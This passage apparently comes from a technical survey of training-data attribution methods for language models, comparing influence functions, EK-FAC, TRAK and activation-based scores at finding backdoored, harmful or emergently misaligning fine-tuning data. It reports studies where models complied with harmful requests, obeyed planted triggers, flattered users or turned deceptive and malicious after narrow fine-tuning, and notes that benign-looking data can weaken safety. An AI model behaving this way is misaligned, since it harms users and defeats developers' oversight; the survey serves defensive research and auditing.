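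Subtracting an incorrect version made little difference for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but it was necessary for reflexives and polarity items. An auditor tracing an ordinary answer would have no ready-made incorrect version to subtract.

Filtering errors also make these percentages less accurate. In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught 78% of the existential "there" sentences and 62% of the wh-islands. The missed sentences stayed in the filtered corpus and count as wrong answers if a method ranks them highly.

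Two methods can have a similar share of hits but produce different rankings. In a small check with 16 queries per construction, two ways of applying EK-FAC had rank correlations as low as 0.20, even though their top-ten percentages were within a few points of the best. None of these results involves a last-layer gradient score, because all three influence methods left out the output head and the embeddings.

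### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence contains the construction or states the fact being tested. Indirect evidence does neither but still helps the model learn it. Most of the other highly ranked sentences in the grammar tests looked like indirect evidence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. In the tests of polarity items such as "anymore", some sentences contained a negation or a polarity item, but not both.

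For facts, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences on Wikipedia contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Some of the sentences with one name had been removed for the filtered model, but they still counted as misses because a hit required both names. Others stated the same relation for a different place or person. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these verbless sentences on scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

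Retraining can test whether indirect evidence affects the model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models of about 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on several hundred minimal pairs. Their query loss, like the contrast score, compares the correct sentence with the incorrect one in each pair.

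They set aside the direct evidence and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested the models on different pairs.

For every phenomenon and every model, removing the phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing one phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences weren't simply useful for grammar in general. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search also lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence.

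For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage too. Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences by influence and the direct ones at random, so this doesn't show that indirect evidence is more useful per sentence. The boundary between direct and indirect evidence also depends partly on how they are defined. The filter for passives covers only the words used in the test, so a passive with a different verb counts as indirect evidence.

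Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million examples, each labelled with the facts it states. Removing all 11,522 examples that state any of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by 9 points. Removing the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC lowered it by 30 points, even though that set contained on average only 17% of the examples stating each fact.

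Removing the examples EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation by about 11 points, compared with 1 point when the labelled examples were removed. EK-FAC's selection therefore included examples from which the model learns what kind of answer a question requires, and these affect much more than the behaviour being traced. Like Chang and colleagues' tail-patch results, the test suggests that an example can be influential without stating the fact.

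### Redundancy and distractors

Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark from invented facts to see what makes attribution fail. In its main task, they taught the model Qwen3.5-4B that each made-up function always returns one particular value (f7 always returns v7, for example). They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. Some versions added one distractor for each real document. A distractor, such as "The output of g7(42) is v7", copies the wording of the test query but concerns a different function.

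The next table shows results for 50 facts, averaged over two or three training runs for the methods that use the model. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. Random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
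| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Final-activation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Redundancy may not be the only reason for the declines. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps nearly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times with one document per fact but only four times with 50. Compression also hurt TRAK. The version in the table reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, while one that kept 126,976 still scored 0.51 with 50 documents per fact.

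Ranking distractors above the real documents looks like an error, because models trained without distractors answered the queries more accurately. This is despite the fact that distractors train the model to produce v7 in the query's exact format, so they could in principle be indirect evidence. The error arose partly because the score was averaged over a document's tokens, which favours a 12-token distractor over a 240-token document. Summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC's average recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44.

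Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters less than redundancy or distractors. That holds for most methods, but EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 for 50 facts to 0.22 for 100 when each fact had ten documents. In a second task, where the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, EK-FAC averaged 0.19. BM25 scored 1.00 because each rule's documents shared distinctive words with the query.

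The benchmark also tests the last layer only partially. Training changed the new words' entries in the output head, which this model shares with its embeddings, but the gradient methods used only gradients from the LoRA adapters. On the sorting task, final-activation similarity scored 0.29 with 50 documents per fact, compared with 0.12 for EK-FAC, but 0.10 or less with 5 to 30 documents.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to words that the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct token, then:

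gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so a well-learned "v7" contributes almost nothing to its document's score. Switching to log-odds gradients and averaging only each document's ten highest token scores raised the gradient product's average recall from 0.07 to 1.00 without distractors and from 0.00 to 0.99 with them. EK-FAC reached 0.55 on the sorting task. In the removal test on 50 real facts, removing EK-FAC's selection did 46 points of damage with both changes, up from 30 without them. Averaging only the top ten token scores made little difference there, so most of the gain came from the log-odds gradients.

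### Why duplicates defeat leave-one-out reasoning

A one-parameter model shows how fast duplicates shrink the effect of removing one copy. Suppose each of k identical documents adds a loss of half the squared distance between the parameter and 1, and a penalty of half the squared parameter pulls it toward 0. Training then sets the parameter to k/(k + 1). The query has the same loss as each document.

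| Copies | Query loss | Rise after removing one copy | Influence estimate for one copy | Rise after removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.496 |

With ten copies, each correctly gets a score close to zero, although together they are the only reason the model can reproduce the fact. The ten estimates sum to 0.0075, about 1/66 of the effect of removing all ten copies. An auditor who looked only at the highest-scoring documents could miss all of them.

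*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of documents in a group. The term is positive when both documents would move the model in directions that affect the query similarly. Adding these terms ranked the effects of removing groups better than simple addition did in all six tests, on models up to the size of ResNet-9. But the correction still assumes that the parameters move in a straight line as documents are removed. In the ten-copy example, it raises the estimate only from 0.0075 to 0.011.

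Sindlinger and colleagues avoided part of the problem by removing exact repeats before training, which cut their openly licensed corpus from 341 million sentences to 163 million. Exact matching does not detect paraphrases, such as the 50 differently worded documents about one function in Yu and colleagues' benchmark.

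## Harmful and backdoored fine-tuning data: influence scores against simple baselines

Auditors of alignment data often look for examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests and examples that plant a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one behind *LoRIF*) planted both kinds in fine-tuning data. Comparing last-layer activations worked far better than influence functions for finding them.

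### Finding planted examples

Li and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA adapters on the attention query and value matrices. They tested a plain gradient product, LiSSA with ten steps, and DataInf. Their baseline, representation similarity, compared final-layer activations at the last token.

The training data for the first task contains 20 harmful requests with compliant answers and 20, 60 or 230 ordinary instructions. Given a new harmful response, a method should rank those 20 examples highest. In the second task, a method should find training examples of the same class as the query. The classes are five emotions, ten ways of altering a sentence, or ten types of arithmetic problem. The third task uses one, three or five different triggers, added to harmful requests, and a method should find the training examples with the same trigger as the query.

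Coverage is the share of the top n examples that belong to the right category, where n is the number of examples in that category. The table gives coverage for Llama-2 and then Mistral. The random figures for triggers assume an equally large group of examples without a trigger.

| Task | Random | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 20 of 40 | 50% | 65%, 52% | 66%, 52% | 59%, 43% | 98%, 98% |
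| Harmful, 20 of 80 | 25% | 33%, 27% | 34%, 27% | 24%, 28% | 50%, 48% |
| Harmful, 20 of 250 | 8% | 13%, 11% | 14%, 11% | 14%, 10% | 51%, 16% |
| Emotions | 20% | 23%, 26% | 23%, 26% | 28%, 25% | 48%, 73% |
| Sentence changes | 10% | 13%, 28% | 13%, 28% | 24%, 21% | 98%, 99% |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 85%, 75% | 85%, 75% | 85%, 68% | 100%, 100% |
| One trigger | 50% | 73%, 73% | 73%, 73% | 76%, 79% | 100%, 98% |
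| Three triggers | 25% | 21%, 28% | 24%, 28% | 35%, 28% | 99%, 95% |
| Five triggers | 17% | 25%, 19% | 25%, 19% | 27%, 18% | 91%, 89% |

The influence methods were close to chance on most tasks. Representation similarity did much better. When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, the example it ranked first was harmful at least 96% of the time on both models. But on Mistral, only about three of its top 20 were harmful, so deleting those 20 would have left most of the harmful data in place.

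The backdoor task may also suit the baseline unusually well. The triggers came at the end of the request, so if "last token position" means the end of the prompt, the activations there would directly reflect the trigger.

### Do the three explanations hold up?

Li and colleagues first blame the inverse-Hessian step. They argue that the loss of a fine-tuned language model is flat in most directions, so after damping the inverse is almost the same in every direction and the influence function reduces to a gradient product. But the few curved directions can still change the ranking, because training gradients often lie in them. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0 in the others, damping of 0.1 gives an inverse of about 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the rest, a hundredfold difference.

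The paper illustrates its argument with random matrices, not the models' own Hessians. It also points out that LiSSA and the gradient product gave similar results, but LiSSA can need thousands of steps, and after ten its result may be close to the gradient product. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian differently, didn't always match the gradient product. On Llama-2, DataInf's first choice was right for 39% of the sentence-change queries, compared with 14% for the gradient product. The evidence therefore points to a poor inversion and doesn't show that a good one would be useless.

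Their second explanation is that it is unclear whether the models had converged. During fine-tuning, the influence methods' accuracy was low and unstable, while representation similarity stayed accurate. This fits Garima and colleagues' finding that the last checkpoint can be a poor choice. Training on the harmful mixtures also ran for up to 50 epochs, so the models may have learned some answers so well that the gradients for those answers nearly vanished. Both are problems with scoring from a single checkpoint, and methods that follow the training run may avoid them.

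The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Llama-2's parameters moved the same distance, 0.13, whether it was fine-tuned on harmful or ordinary data, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. However, an influence function multiplies the movement by the query gradient rather than using distance alone, so two moves of equal length can have very different effects.

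The two models seem to have moved in different directions, since they ended up 0.18 apart, which is the distance two perpendicular moves of 0.13 would give. The models trained on harmful and mixed data also moved in nearly perpendicular directions, yet they behaved alike. This supports the weaker claim that models with different parameters can behave similarly. Li and colleagues did not measure movement along the query gradient, which would have tested the influence function itself.

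### Would better settings have helped?

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra reply that these tests used default implementations and averaged influence over all layers. They got better results by choosing layers and combining scores differently, but they tested this on flipped labels in classification tasks, not on harmful or backdoored data.

Scaling the gradients helps influence scores find harmful data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones. They found that short responses have larger gradients because the loss is averaged over tokens, which distorts a plain gradient product. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every harmful example ranks above every ordinary one and about 0.05, the share of harmful examples, if the ranking is random. On three models, TracIn scored 0.12 to 0.26. Normalizing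 the gradients layer by layer raised this to between 0.33 and 0.59. LESS, which adjusts training gradients for the optimizer and then uses cosine similarity, scored 0.59 to 0.73.

No method based on parameter gradients scored above 0.12 on the backdoor task. RepT, the paper's own method, combines activations with activation gradients and scored almost 1 on both tasks.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested EK-FAC, the stronger curvature method that Li and colleagues had left out. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, they added safe refusals of similar harmful requests, which a method should not flag. The table gives average precision over three unsafe datasets.

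| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama-3.2 1B | Pythia 1B, refusals added | Llama-3.2 1B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| EK-FAC | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Representation similarity | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

EK-FAC was only slightly better than the gradient product, and adding refusals removed most of that advantage. *Under the Influence* also cites evidence that EK-FAC and gradient products without curvature often perform similarly after fine-tuning. Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on an 8-billion-parameter model, the size Li and colleagues tested, because it took too much memory and compute, so there is no direct replication at that size.

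WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, scored 0.83, and 0.82 with refusals added. It beat every attribution method on these two models.

These tests used held-out unsafe answers as queries, whereas an auditor would usually start from a response the model generated. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's own unsafe responses instead, EK-FAC's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on one dataset. On the other two, it fell from 0.50 and 1.00 to less than 0.01, about the score of a random ranking.

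### Detecting a category and estimating an effect

Li and colleagues treat the 20 harmful training examples as the most influential ones, and their fine-tuning runs support this for the group as a whole. Harmful requests succeeded less than 1% of the time after Llama-2 was trained on ordinary data alone, but 90% of the time after it was trained on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data. The runs don't show which of the 20 examples mattered most, or whether half of them would have been enough.

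Some uses require only detection. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses a simplified K-FAC score to tell suspicious prompts from benign ones, and the score is not meant to estimate influence faithfully. But repairing a model also requires knowing how removing the flagged examples would change it.

Jiao and colleagues found that detecting harmful examples well does not guarantee that removing them will repair the model well. On Llama-3.1 8B, representation similarity had an average precision of 0.99 and LESS had 0.63. The researchers then removed the 30 examples each method ranked highest and fine-tuned again. The table shows how often each resulting model fully complied with unsafe requests.

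| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Removing the training examples that LESS selected made the model safer on all three datasets, even though LESS was worse at ranking unsafe examples above ordinary ones. On ToxicChat, removing them improved safety more than removing all 97 unsafe examples. LESS may have selected ordinary examples that also weaken safety, but noise is an equally plausible explanation. Judging from the percentages, each test probably used only 10 to 30 prompts, and there was no control that removed examples at random.

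Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger appeared in one context with a wrong answer. Another 500 were decoys, with the same kind of trigger in a different context and the right answer. The trained model gave the wrong answer 81% of the time when the trigger appeared in the first context.

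Here representation similarity scored 0.49, with large differences between training runs, and it picked decoys about twice as often as chance. TracIn scored 0.48 with the usual loss as the query and 0.87 with the logit of the wrong answer, which isolates the behaviour in question. Removing TracIn's top 500 examples and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate to 5%, the same as removing all 500 poisoned examples. Removing representation similarity's top 500 left the success rate at 57% on average.

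With the same logit, a gradient product that didn't sum over checkpoints scored only 0.22, which supports the earlier suspicion that using a single checkpoint was part of the problem. The ranking of methods varies across models, though. TracIn was also clearly the best method on Gemma-2 9B, but on Llama-3.1 8B it scored 0.46, while representation similarity scored 0.63. These language-model tests included neither EK-FAC nor unrolling.

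The last layer did worse than earlier layers in a related experiment on the same science questions. To find examples with corrupted answers, Li and colleagues combined activation similarity with gradient signals from the query and the training example. Average precision was about 0.98 at layers 24, 28 and 32, but at most 0.56 at the last layer. Activation similarity alone scored 0.10, the same as chance, at all four layers.

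Conversely, harmless-looking examples can have harmful effects. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Luxi He and colleagues, who chose 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random benign examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions, and none contained harmful content. If a method flagged them, a benchmark that labels examples by their content would count them all as false alarms.

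Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to a fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. They compared gradients from only the last four transformer blocks because, in a test on maths questions, two blocks did noticeably worse and six or eight added little. Removing the 20% of examples that best matched unsafe responses, then training on the rest, reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. This worked better than filtering with a language model that judged the text. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems.

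## Emergent misalignment: removing the most influential examples and retraining

A model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow subject can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues credit its discovery to Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. When the training conversations presented the same code as teaching material, the effect largely disappeared. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice also produces the effect. One proposed explanation is that such data strengthen a harmful persona the model learned in pretraining.

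Emergent misalignment is a hard test for attribution because the training examples and the harmful answers can be about different subjects, leaving few shared keywords to search for. But the fine-tuning runs are short enough that researchers can check an attribution method by removing the examples it ranks as most influential and retraining.

### Scoring 5,900 pieces of bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B separately on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 examples from each. In each run, they trained LoRA adapters on all the linear layers for one pass through the data. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment,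 and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. This judge rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned, but after fine-tuning it rated over 40% as misaligned.

The query had to represent misalignment in general, not one particular answer. Paulo and colleagues took ten of the misaligned model's answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by its score from the judge minus the average score for that question. For example, scores of 8, 5 and 2 give weights of 3, 0 and −3. The weights add up to zero, so whatever the answers have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out. The judge's scores thus provide the contrast that incorrect sentences provided in *Under the Influence*.

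They scored the training examples with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity of gradients at the final checkpoint. Both scores used only the adapters' gradients. They trained 12 models for each way of filtering the data, using four random seeds and three data orders. The table shows the approximate share of misaligned answers after training on career advice.

| Examples removed | Ranked by influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
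|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Top 20% | 40% | No significant change |
| Bottom 20% | Almost 55% | 47% |

Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed the misalignment rate, so the influence scores reflected real differences between examples. Even so, removing the highest-scoring 20% still left a badly misaligned model. EK-FAC did slightly better than gradient similarity across the three datasets. Ranking by training loss or length predicted little or nothing, so the scores clearly reflected more than how badly the model fitted each example, unlike in the tests with flipped labels. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same made almost no difference.

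The examples at the two ends of the ranking do read differently. In one of the ten highest-ranked examples, a returning employee is told to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the ten lowest-ranked, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course and gets a recommendation for a beginners' course, which is unhelpful but hardly malicious.

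### Why removing a fifth of the data does so little

Training on small parts of the data had much larger effects. A random 5% of the data (about 300 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues chose. They also split the ranking into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. Misalignment generally rose with predicted influence, so the scores are informative throughout the ranking, not only at its ends. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, the rate was about 20 points lower for the lowest-ranked group and 20 points higher for the highest.

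If a few hundred examples are enough to misalign the model, the 4,720 that remain after removing a fifth are more than enough. The same redundancy makes duplicated documents hard to trace. Training on only the least influential 5% of examples still misaligned the model. Part of the difference between groups comes from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20%, it gave bad advice on the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

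The cause may also be spread over parts of many examples. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored single tokens in 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice:

token score = log-probability after fine-tuning − log-probability before

They then trained new, smaller models on the same text but ignored the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the share of misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4%, while ignoring a random 40% of tokens gave 8.0%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, compared with 6.4% when random tokens were ignored.

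Ignoring the high-scoring tokens removed more of the training signal than ignoring the same number at random, because those tokens also tended to have high losses. The Llama model also learned less of the bad advice, with a perplexity of 12.5 on held-out examples compared with 6.3 after normal training. Masud and Parvez trained only one model per condition. Still, the result suggests that attribution methods that can only keep or discard whole examples may be too coarse.

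In Llama, many of the high-scoring tokens, such as "completely" and "perfectly", expressed unwarranted certainty. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that influential examples were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, though the correlation was moderate. In Qwen, the pattern arose mostly because some words are rarer than others.

### Harmfulness and influence

WildGuard, the text classifier that did so well in Jiao and colleagues' tests, was less useful here because it labelled all the bad advice unsafe. Paulo and colleagues therefore ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to that label. They acknowledge that these probabilities are not calibrated for this kind of task and that better harmfulness scores may exist.

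They also trained on an equal mixture of good and bad advice, so that WildGuard had both kinds to distinguish. WildGuard's AUC, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one, was 0.9998, while EK-FAC's was 0.9171. Yet retraining without the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than retraining without WildGuard's top 20%.

These results are compatible because AUC measures the whole ranking, while the filter uses only the top fifth. Half of the mixture was bad advice, so a method could fill its top fifth with bad examples even if it ranked good and bad examples poorly further down. All of the examples WildGuard selected were bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's, so EK-FAC's small advantage must come from which bad examples it selected.

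Rosser and Lee got a much worse result for EK-FAC in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and fine-tuned again. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. The activation-shift score compares how fine-tuning changed the activations on a training example with how it changed them on prompts that elicit the behaviour.

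| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

This test depends more on detection than the one by Paulo and colleagues, because a filter had to find nearly all the bad examples, not just the worst. The bad half was also all about finance, so a method could do well by recognising the subject. But detection can't explain everything in the table, because EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation-shift score did, and the retrained model still had twice the rate of misalignment. Rosser and Lee give a single rate for each method and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so some of the gap may be chance. Their EK-FAC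 query may also have lacked the weighting by judge scores that removes what good and bad answers have in common.

### Rankings from other models

An outside auditor may want to compute scores on a small open model and apply them to a larger or closed one. Paulo and colleagues tested whether scores carry over in this way, using gradient similarity on ten more Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned after training on the same data, but the examples ranked most influential differed between models.

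On the car advice dataset, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On the other two datasets, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Scores from two training runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85, so the ceiling is below 1. When Paulo and colleagues filtered the data for OLMo, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B with another model's scores, misalignment usually changed less than when they used the model's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage. In the Qwen 2.5 family, filtering the 7-billion-parameter model's data with the 14-billion-parameter model's scores had only about half the effect of using the smaller model's own scores.

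A ranking computed on one model can still be good enough for filtering another model's training data. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients for their jailbreak test on a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Filtering with the resulting scores cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 11.7% to 7.0%, compared with 9.7% after random removal. On OLMo 2 1B, the rate fell from 48.3% to 41.3%, compared with 48.0% after random removal.

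### Influence on a concept

A query built from particular answers also reflects their wording. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a model recommends buying a weapon for revenge and incidentally mentions identity checks and freedom-of-speech law. An influence function for that answer gave high scores to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a direction v in the model's activations. Researchers find such a direction by contrasting activations for, say, "evil" and ordinary answers. The dot product of v with the activations a at some layer then measures how strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence estimates how a training example changes this measurement for a given query:

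concept influence = −(gradient of v · a(query))ᵀ × (inverse Hessian) × (training gradient)

With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on the example strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest or lowest, retrained the model, and had a language model rate its answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

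For evil answers from Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, ahead of an ordinary influence function computed with EK-FAC. Small selections again had large effects. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the most influential 10% to 20% gave around 10.

### From influence to a dot product

Concept Influence takes about as long to compute as an influence function. Kowal and colleagues also tested two scores that use only activations and are much faster to compute, and showed how to derive them from Concept Influence through a series of simplifications.

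By the chain rule, the effect of the parameters on the concept passes through the activations. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. The query gradient is then J(query)ᵀv, and the training gradient is J(train)ᵀg. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives:

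score ≈ −vᵀ × J(query) J(train)ᵀ × g

The product of the two J matrices describes how far a change that the training example makes to the model carries over to the query. Replacing this product with the identity matrix as well leaves:

score ≈ −v · g

The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. The next step swaps it for the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the response that the model would have written itself. This gives the projection difference:

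projection difference = v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

Leaving out the model's own response gives the simplest score, the vector filter:

vector filter = v · a(training response)

The last two steps can change the ranking. Suppose v is (1, 0). Example A has activations (3, 1), and the model's own response to the same prompt has (2.9, 1). Example B has (1, 2), and the model's own response has (−1, 2). The vector filter gives 3 for A and 1 for B, but the projection difference gives 0.1 for A and 2 for B. Example A expresses the concept strongly, but the model's own response expresses it almost as strongly, so training on A would change little.

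Kowal and colleagues are generous in calling these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. Replacing −g with a difference between two activations is plausible, but the two vectors are not guaranteed to point in the same direction. Discarding the J matrices is a bigger step, because the query entered the formula only through them. Suppose two training examples both have a −v · g of 2, but 90% of the first one's effect carries over to the query and only 10% of the second one's. Their scores should be 1.8 and 0.2, but the simplified formula gives both 2.

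For 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds, and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds. The time for Concept Influence excludes estimating the inverse Hessian, so the gap between it and the vector filter is larger than the reported factor of 20.

### Where the cheap scores fail

The simplified formulas should do worst when the training data are far from the situations in which the concept appears, because the effects of training are then least likely to carry over in full. Kowal and colleagues found this pattern. The simplified formulas beat the influence function on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resemble the evil answers. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference became less reliable. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradient-based methods when the fine-tuning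 data differ a lot from the test questions, and activation-based methods when the two are similar.

An auditor can't always tell in advance which case applies. Emergent misalignment is worrying because the harm appears far from the training data, and the scores that take little compute are weakest there. The pattern also has exceptions. The projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on two of the datasets, and all the methods based on a concept direction beat the influence function on Llama.

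Kowal and colleagues also tested a dataset that had not been deliberately corrupted, the OpenAssistant conversations (OASST1), in which about 2% to 3% of the data is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Filtering greatly reduces the amount of training, but the full dataset had raised the evil score by less than two points out of 100, so this is a weak test of whether the method makes a model safer.

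### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee's main experiment used no planted data. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its real fine-tuning data. They tried to remove seven behaviours, including presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, ranked by EK-FAC, a probe, activations or a language-model judge, and retrained.

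For most behaviours, no method did better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use these combinations less often. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering with either the probe or the judge could reduce.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any chat data would bring out. When they trained a model on coding problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared, though refusal did not increase. If they are right, even a perfect attribution method would have failed their test, because no small part of the fine-tuning data caused the behaviours. They used small adapters and a fraction of the usual data, so a full training run might give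 different results.

### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Developers also align models by training them on preferences. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has an accepted and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted one more likely relative to the other. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), traces a fault that arose naturally during OLMo 2 7B's DPO training. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, but afterwards it complied with them.

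Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the model had changed in this way. For each prompt, they subtracted the old response's activations from the new response's, then averaged the results into a single direction. They scored each of the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between its accepted and rejected responses matched that direction. This score is close to the projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own.

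Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest probe scores and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. This was a larger reduction than either a language-model judge or the gradient method LESS achieved, although both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge.

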